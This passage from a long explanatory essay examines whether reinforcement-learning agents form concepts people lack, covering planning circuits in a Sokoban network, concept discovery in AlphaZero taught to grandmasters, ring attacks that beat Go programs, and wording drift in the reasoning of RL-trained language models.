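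Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover those ten to fifty moves ahead. This lets the network store two pushes for the same square. If one box must cross it rightward now and another downward later, the network holds the second push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The filters between channels build the paths. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6, so the agent must push it right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. One set of filters detects the box and the target and activates "box right" at columns 2 and 5. A second set, the plan-extension filters, copies activity to the next square. One round adds column 3 from the left and column 4 from the right, which completes the path. Other extension filters add turns to a path by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's.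 Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

Walls produce negative activity, which the extension filters spread back along the path as they do positive activity. This weakens a route that has hit a dead end and lets another one grow. To test this, the researchers found squares where a planned push had faded beside negative activity, and made that activity positive. The change kept the push from fading 85% of the time in the long-term channels and 49% of the time in the short-term channels.

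When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. In one level, both routes stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed path channels and extension filters of the same kind.

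A follow-up paper, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), compared Sokoban networks that carry memory between moves with networks that don't, using roughly equal amounts of computation. The best network with memory had four layers and scored higher than the best one without, which had eight. This supports the idea that carrying work over between moves is important, and is consistent with a network continuing an unfinished plan instead of starting again, although the experiment measured scores and not plans.

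### An inaccurate label and an accurate old word

"Model-free" correctly describes how DRC learned but is a poor description of what the trained network does. The extension filters encode where a box will be after a push, and the negative activity at walls marks impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, which "model-free" seems to rule out. The label belongs to the code vocabulary, and nothing in the training method prevents the network from learning to compute a model if doing so earns reward.

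The Sokoban networks were trained to score points on puzzles where planning happens to help. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a paper on language models, inaccurately describes them as "trained for planning".

The word "planning" works much better, and it meets McDermott's demand that a label be justified. Calling the network's computation planning leads to predictions that could have failed, for instance that writing a new route into the network will send the agent along it. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because activity faded along the longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair this. They multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

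More specific human descriptions fit less well, including the natural one that the agent prefers short routes because each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because their two ends meet sooner. To show this, they started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. Its criterion is closer to "which route is finished first and most strongly", a distinction that takes only a few words to state but that few players would think to draw.

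Whether DRC's planning counts as "search" is also debatable. In 2024 the FAR.AI team concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the time the network needed did not match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, does. A year later they had found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, and they called the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The newer evidence shows that the network chooses between plans, but whether this is search under the team's earlier definition depends on whether strength of activity can stand in for value. The experiment with the two routes suggests that it does so only roughly.

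Lovelace's objection is somewhat weaker here, because nobody wrote the extension filters or told the network to work from both ends. But besides setting a reward, people gave the network a memory in the shape of the board, had it compute several times per move, and chose puzzles that are hard to solve with short-sighted play. Turing might have seen these choices as a hint. The memory was apparently not essential, since both Bush's group and the FAR.AI team report some evidence of plans in a type of image-recognition network without it.

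### Whether they found planning because they looked for it

In one sense they obviously did. Bush and colleagues chose two concepts that a planner would need, and their probes could find only those.

However, the tests could have found no evidence of planning. The probes might have done no better than those trained on the board, and the edits no better than random ones. The agent's ability to benefit from extra time also emerged during training together with the two concepts. The FAR.AI team inspected all 96 channels without relying on a probe's labels, although the researchers already knew what earlier probes had found.

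An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the choice of concepts matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans. They withheld the findings of the original study, which Chung had also worked on, and divided them into 11 items for scoring. Teams working in Station, Du and Chung's own research environment, recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 (about 75%) but missed that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for early on and never reached useful interventions.

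The experiment does not independently test whether "planning" is the right word, because the research question already contained it. It also shows how a research question can narrow what counts as a result. Du and Chung asked one of the original paper's authors to rate 24 research proposals from the AI agents, none of which overlapped with the known findings. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, explaining that they dealt with minor details that would reveal little about the main question. That may well be fair, but someone looking for unfamiliar concepts might want to read the low-rated proposals.

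The account of DRC leaves much unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the future moves of the agent and boxes. The predictions had a correlation with the actual activity of about 66% for the box channels and 51% for the agent channels. These are minimum figures, since the prediction used a simple weighted sum and ignored factors such as abandoned routes. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter little, because erasing the memory of all 37 channels outside the path group had a modest effect.

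Some of the agent's behaviour is also puzzling. It sometimes pushes one box a few times, moves to a second and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't say what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can change which plan it follows for no apparent reason. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from levels, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, but in some of them the whole plan later vanished.

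These oddities may be noise from imperfect training, but they are also the most likely place to find a distinction that Sokoban players don't make. Researchers could collect pairs of nearly identical levels in which the agent settles on different plans, find the activity that differs between them, and test whether that activity has the same effect in new levels and helps the agent solve them.

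## AlphaZero and chess ideas new to grandmasters

Researchers have searched AlphaZero for distinctions that chess players do not make, then tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays far better than any person and learned without seeing any human games. Chess suits this research because players have been writing down their ideas for centuries, so it is easier to tell what people already knew than it is in Breakout or Sokoban.

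### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. For a position $z_0$, the network computes

$$(p,v)=f_\theta(z_0)$$

where $p$ gives every possible move a probability, $v$ is the expected result of the game, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The hand-written search explores sequences of moves. It uses $p$ to decide which moves to try first and $v$ to judge the positions it reaches, and it spends most of its effort on the lines that look best.

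The network starts with random weights and learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. Training moves $v$ towards the result of the game and $p$ towards the move probabilities from the search. Because the search looks ahead, its probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. An improved network makes the next searches better, and those searches provide better training targets. The programmers supplied the rules of chess, but not the value of a queen or the advice to keep the king safe.

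### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether AlphaZero had learned known chess concepts, a sensible step before looking for unknown ones. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose makers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and programmed 116 more themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained probes for every layer of the network at many stages of its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

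The probes could read many of these concepts from the trained network, though not perfectly. They usually did badly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier to read. In the Atari games that Anand and colleagues studied, training on reward mostly had the opposite effect. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy changed little until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the network, accuracy typically increased over the first ten of the 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

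To find out which concepts AlphaZero's judgement depended on, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict $v$ from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v=\tanh(w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_Nc_N+b)$$

Each $c$ is the value of a concept in the position, each $w$ is its weight, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights had settled by 128,000 steps near the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material and space began to count after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only after about 32,000 steps.

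Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, described much the same order before he had seen the other results. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. He thought this was mainly because it valued the pieces more accurately. Later versions were better at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

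AlphaZero acquired these concepts in an order not very different from a human pupil's, but its choice of openings narrowed during training, while human players gradually added alternatives to a single favourite. The untrained network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly the same probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits, and a million steps of training reduced this to 2.86 bits. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play.

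McGrath and colleagues note that their probes show correlation, not causation. They also found that some human concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's activity as it improved. The probes grew more accurate at predicting Stockfish's threat score at first, then less accurate. After about 100,000 training steps, they also became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's material score from the later layers. When the researchers split the later layers' activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns. These might only help AlphaZero choose a move, or they might include chess ideas that nobody has named, and a probe for a known concept cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

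### Looking for what only the machine knows

Three years later, several of the same researchers studied the unexplained part. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use $M$ for what machines know and $H$ for what people know, and search for $M-H$, the knowledge that only machines have.

Their example of such knowledge is move 37, which AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), AlphaGo's team estimated the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. But a concept has to group many positions together, and a single move, however rare or strong, cannot show that AlphaGo did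 this.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", by which they mean something useful for a task and free of irrelevant information. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity. To find candidates, they use the choices AlphaZero makes in its search. In any position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers run the network on every position along a chosen line and along a rejected one, and look for a vector $v_c$ that scores the chosen line higher at each step:

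$$\min\ \lVert v_c\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v_c\cdot z_t^{+}\ \geq\ v_c\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\leq T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of the rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimising $\lVert v_c\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written, so the chosen line has to score higher than the rejected one by some margin for the problem to have a useful answer.

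Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected line, and after two moves they are (1, 6, 4) and (3, 4, 2). Only the second number is higher on the chosen line both times. If the margin is 1, the smallest vector that works is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives no weight to the other two numbers. The real layers have up to 16,384 numbers, and the method has no information about what any of them means.

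A plan may also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. For those plans, the researchers reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also add rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, because every extra inequality rules out some vectors that fit by accident.

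People presumably already know most of the ideas in AlphaZero's games. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61% of the available points.

They also looked for the layers where unfamiliar ideas were most likely to be. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and calculated the rank of the activity, which is the number of independent directions needed to account for it:

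| Source of the positions | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games had 412 more independent directions than the human games, about 5% more. Schut and colleagues use the number of independent directions, or rank, as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts. That interpretation is generous because a direction may not correspond to any chess idea, but the comparison gave them a reason to search in layers 19 and 23.

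### Two filters

The search produced many vectors, but a vector that correctly ranks two lines of play may apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a vector only if another network could learn it from examples.

The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the example positions. It trained on some of the examples by adjusting its move probabilities towards those of the final version, and was then tested on examples it had not seen. Another copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to control for the general benefit of learning from a stronger player. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

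For the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of examples were enough for the pupil to match the teacher as often as AlphaZero would have after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the concept examples also improved its play on random positions more than the random examples did. The pupil may therefore have benefited partly because the examples were useful for training in general, and not only because they shared an idea.

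The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took the main directions of activity in the grandmasters' games, $u_i^{h}$, and in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$, and measured how well $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

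The first term is the error left by the best reconstruction from the human games, and the second is the corresponding error for AlphaZero's games. If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty would be 0.2. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every $k$ the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first one. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

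### The grandmasters' test

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. All were current or former world champions and ranked among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the grandmasters looked for the best continuation in positions that illustrated the concepts. In the second, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to infer what the examples had in common.

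| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Results got better on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said an AlphaZero plan was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

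### Why the bishop goes to g5

In one of the puzzles, for example, the grandmaster chose to put White's bishop on e3 on move nine, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

Although White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move, the pawn on h6 weakens the defences around Black's king, which becomes important a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen captures the pawn left there. Black's knight then moves to g4, exposing White's queen to Black's bishop. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

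By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White just continues to develop pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 and lost otherwise, so the sacrifice works only because of the apparently wasted bishop move.

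A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White quietly moves the queen to d2 and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of White's own king. The sacrifice gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed the queen move too, and described the pawn advance as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

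### Did they learn the concepts?

The scores could have other explanations, including practice. No group of grandmasters spent the same time on puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved anyway. The study did include such a comparison for the artificial pupil. Schut and colleagues explain that the players had little time and that the team preferred to cover many concepts because it could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

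Chance also matters with so few puzzles. The player who improved the most began with 0 of 12, a score that was probably due in part to bad luck. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If eight changes were positive, three were zero and two were negative, and they add up to 11 puzzles, they vary too much for the standard error to be below 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin.

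The players may also have improved because seeing a dozen positions in which the natural move was wrong had taught them to look for strange moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues accept that this priming may account for part of the improvement, but they reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so they have less to gain from such a hint than weaker players would. This is plausible, but the first grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson and five after it, so even a world-class player evidently had some room to benefit from a hint.

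To control for both practice and priming, each grandmaster could study AlphaZero's solutions for only half of the concepts and take the final test on all of them. Practice and a general taste for odd moves should help equally with both halves, so if the players improved more on the concepts they had studied, they would have learned something about them.

Another problem is that solutions were counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's moves. McGrath and colleagues had trained AlphaZero four times, and the resulting networks disagreed about a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, in which Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. A player who had learned from one of these networks would often fail a test based on another's moves.

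The puzzles were probably better than this example suggests, because Schut and colleagues used the full search and excluded lines that it rated about the same. AlphaZero is also much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice is usually a good guide, but agreeing with it more often does not necessarily mean playing better. An independent engine could help check whether the grandmasters improved by rating their moves before and after the lesson. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

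There is some evidence from Go, outside the laboratory, that people can learn from such programs. A 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues found that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, mentions the paper in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) when he looks back on move 37. The finding makes it more believable that the grandmasters learned something, but becoming less bound by habit is different from acquiring a particular concept.

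### Are the ideas new?

The novelty filter relied entirely on measurements inside AlphaZero's own network. The "human" directions come from running grandmasters' games through that network, so they describe how AlphaZero represents those games, not how grandmasters think about them. A player may know an idea that rarely appears in games, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply draw finer distinctions in the kinds of positions that occur there.

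Schut and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that people's judgements of novelty are subjective, since almost any complicated chess idea resembles a known one. They add that the input rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for the human games (728 against 730), so a greater variety of positions does not explain the higher rank inside the network. This is weak support, because two sets of games can have the same input rank and still contain very different positions. The grandmasters' surprise is probably better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, although it comes from only four people.

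One can also describe the Bg5 plan entirely in old terms, since players have long known about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues agree that the elements are familiar but say that their combination in these positions was new. They also argue that any description in ordinary language is bound to make a concept sound like existing ones, because it can use only existing words, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

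A new concept can be a combination of old ideas. A fork is easy to define in simpler terms, but the word is useful because it names a kind of position that calls for a certain kind of play. The question for AlphaZero's concept is whether the Bg5 and Qd2 puzzles belong together. The researchers suggest that both involve a quiet move that improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples share or why they should form one distinct concept.

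The researchers tried to clarify the concept by graphing its relations to known ones. The concept had a positive link to White's space, which fits the pawn advance on b4, and another to recapturing material, which fits both plans. These links relate the concept to familiar ideas but do not define it.

People can explain each position in ordinary chess language, but so far nobody can state the rule that groups the positions. This is close to the partial failure of translation that Davidson allowed for. The rule may be complicated, or the vector may combine several different ideas. The student network's success on new examples counts somewhat against the second possibility, though the network also improved on random positions.

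*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, a newer paper, introduces BinProp, a method for finding reusable concepts in both games and using them to explain moves in words. In its evaluation of eight language models, explanations of chess moves often relied on surface observations rather than ideas that carry over to other positions. Besides being fluent, an explanation of the move to g5 would therefore have to help someone predict where else AlphaZero would play in the same way.

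Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero plays differently because people develop strong expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece on h5. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the opposite side. Every player understands regrouping, but few would consider it at that moment. If much of AlphaZero's advantage is like this, it comes more from applying familiar concepts where people have learned not to than from having extra ones.

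### Human concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) go further in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, arguing that the early layers of another chess network represent chess much as people do, while its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

The network is an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero learned by self-play. Studying it can therefore show what happens to human concepts in a strong chess network, but not how reinforcement learning affects them.

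Lomasov and colleagues probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away). The best probes were right 77 to 86% of the time on ordinary positions. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50 and 65% by layer 15, not much better than guessing.

They also tested Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. Accuracy fell from 84 to 72% for knight outposts, but only from 77 to 73% for control of the centre. The researchers conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. The network's play is better evidence for this than the probes are. Its Elo rating drops from about 2750 in ordinary chess to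 near amateur level in Chess960, whereas the probes' lower accuracy might only mean that they had learned something peculiar to their training positions.

The evidence doesn't establish that the deeper layers are alien. As with the Othello network, a concept that a probe misses may still be present in another form, so a failed probe doesn't indicate that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it. The final layers also have a narrower function than the early ones. Once the network has used an outpost to choose a move, it may no longer need to represent the outpost in a form that a probe can read.

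The probes may have had too few training examples. One of the three types, a small neural network that took all 80,896 numbers in a layer as input, scored only 57 to 67% where the simplest type scored 77 to 86%. With enough examples, a probe that uses more of the layer should do at least as well. There were only 1,500 ordinary positions in the collection, so some of the information that seems to disappear could still be there.

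McGrath and colleagues used larger samples and found a milder version of the same pattern in AlphaZero, where the readability of most concepts levelled off or declined in the later layers. Both results suggest that human concepts describe the early processing of a position better than the final choice of a move. Only Schut and colleagues ask whether people could learn something from the processing that human concepts don't describe.

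### The rings that Go programs misjudge

A program can surpass every human player and still lack a concept that amateurs have. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that strong Go programs badly misjudge the safety of groups that form a ring.

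"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The opponent plays so badly in general that amateurs defeat it, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a setting well above the best human level. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the group.

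KataGo still lost 72% of the games even when it examined ten million positions per move, which could take over an hour. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone. People have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

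KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that used a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the updated KataGo, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, also using a ring, won 81% of games against it at a lower search setting after using less than 5% as much computing power.

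To a person, these rings differ only in minor details and are about equally hard to defend against. The program seems to have learned about particular rings without learning what they have in common. Similarly, the Breakout agent's response to a tunnel did not move when researchers moved the tunnel, though the network's design may have been partly responsible. Tseng and colleagues tested whether design was also a factor in Go by building a professional-level program around a vision transformer, which lacks the small sliding filters of KataGo's network, and found that ring attacks beat that program too.

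They conclude that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. However, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's internal activity differed clearly between a ring and an almost identical position in which one changed stone broke it. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of layer 26, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. So the network's activity depends on whether the ring is closed, but the network does not use the difference to judge correctly whether the group is safe.

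Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who exploits its blind spot, so training does little to correct a mistake about rings. It may judge groups accurately in games between copies of KataGo, just as the Pong agent could use the opponent's paddle successfully until somebody froze the paddle. People learn Go from varied opponents and from explanations, and they can tell a novice in a few words how to defend a ring.

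## Language models trained by reinforcement and the words they use

DQN started with random weights, so anything it learned to represent about Breakout had to come from images and points. A language model, by contrast, starts reinforcement learning after its developers have trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of human writing, and it can already use most human words. The question is whether reinforcement learning then moves the model away from human vocabulary.

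### Reward for the answer, not the wording

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and it receives a reward if the answer is right. The state is the text so far, and each action is the choice of the next token.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the program compares each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

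$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of sixteen responses are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an $A$ of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its $A$ is positive and less likely if its $A$ is negative.

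The reward therefore applies to the whole response, so a clever step, a pointless remark and a word in the wrong language all get credit if the response is correct. DeepSeek also added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, weighted equally with the reward for a right answer, and a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. But it replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow a gradual change in wording without preventing it.

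With this method, the model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model went back over its work. DeepSeek's term for this, an "aha moment", is a designers' metaphor, but the model was using "wait" much as people do.

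### English and Chinese in the same reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek puts this down to the original model, which had learned from text in many languages, but especially these two. For the next model, R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$\text{language reward}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

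Reasoning of 200 words with 30 in the wrong language would earn a reward of 0.85. DeepSeek reports that training with this reward slightly lowered performance. In a test on a smaller model, math results stayed about the same and coding results got slightly worse.

*Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model to reason in the language of the question, then tried leaving out the reward for doing so. Accuracy rose, but the model responded to every question in English. The language reward probably lowered accuracy because it kept the model from using the language it had learned best, so the drop may not mean that a mixture of languages is a better medium for reasoning than either language alone.

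*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model trained on R1's responses. Given mathematics problems in eight languages, the model reasoned in the language of the question for English and Chinese, but often did not for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. A model that switches between two human languages is still using human vocabulary. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also switch languages in the middle of a conversation.

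### Stranger wording

Other changes are harder to explain as a choice between human languages. In the LessWrong post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), 1a3orn reports that "marinade" appeared 8,344 times more often in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 on science puzzles than in ordinary text. Some passages kept repeating words such as "illusions" and "overshadows". According to the technology news site The Decoder, some of these odd words had fairly stable meanings, while others changed meaning from one use to the next. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a term's meaning could also change during training.

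Sullivan and Koller tried to work out when such drift can occur. They compare two probabilities for each combination of reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ to a question $x$: how likely it is in human language, $P$, and how likely the model is to write it, $\pi$. Drift is the average divergence between the two, using the same measure $D$ as in DiscoRL's loss:

$$\text{drift}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(P(z,y\mid x),\ \pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

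They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only the answer, since $z$ can then change in any way that still leads to the right $y$. Drift has a limit in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy written solutions, because those solutions include the reasoning. The first result shows only that unlimited drift is possible, and other researchers have found that reinforcement learning tends to produce a model close to the original.

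Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one 90% of the time. A model that writes exactly the reasoning people would write, but is right 99% of the time, has a drift of about 0.14. If its reasoning stays the same but it is right 99.99% of the time, its drift is about 0.60.

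They accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if people usually fail at a task, a model that wrote ordinary human reasoning and then answered correctly would have to be using that reasoning in a different sense. This is plausible for very hard problems, but the theorem does not show that better answers require stranger words, because it covers easy problems too.

### An experiment on small models

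Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems. They trained some copies by reinforcement and others on written solutions, with five runs of each kind. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut it off at different points and had three other language models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement | Difference in legibility |
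|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.02 |

A negative difference means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than that from written solutions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often gave the right answer and then continued with a new question, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that wording drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when training only has to bring out behaviour the model already has.

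This rule is based on only three models, and a model's reasoning can also be hard to follow because it is bad. In one example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which looks more like a mistake than a new meaning for "dog". Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern when the researchers compared copies with similar accuracy, so bad reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. The copies trained on written solutions also had a consistent style to imitate, which may have made them unusually easy to read.

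The five reinforcement-trained copies of Llama were also worse at following each other's reasoning than the copies trained on written solutions were, and the same was true of Gemma. Each run seems to have changed its wording in a different direction. If one language were best for these problems, separate runs should have moved towards it, as LPG's predictions converged from different starting points. The divergence is therefore some evidence that the new wording is not an improvement, although two equally good languages can also be very different.

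### New meanings, habit or noise

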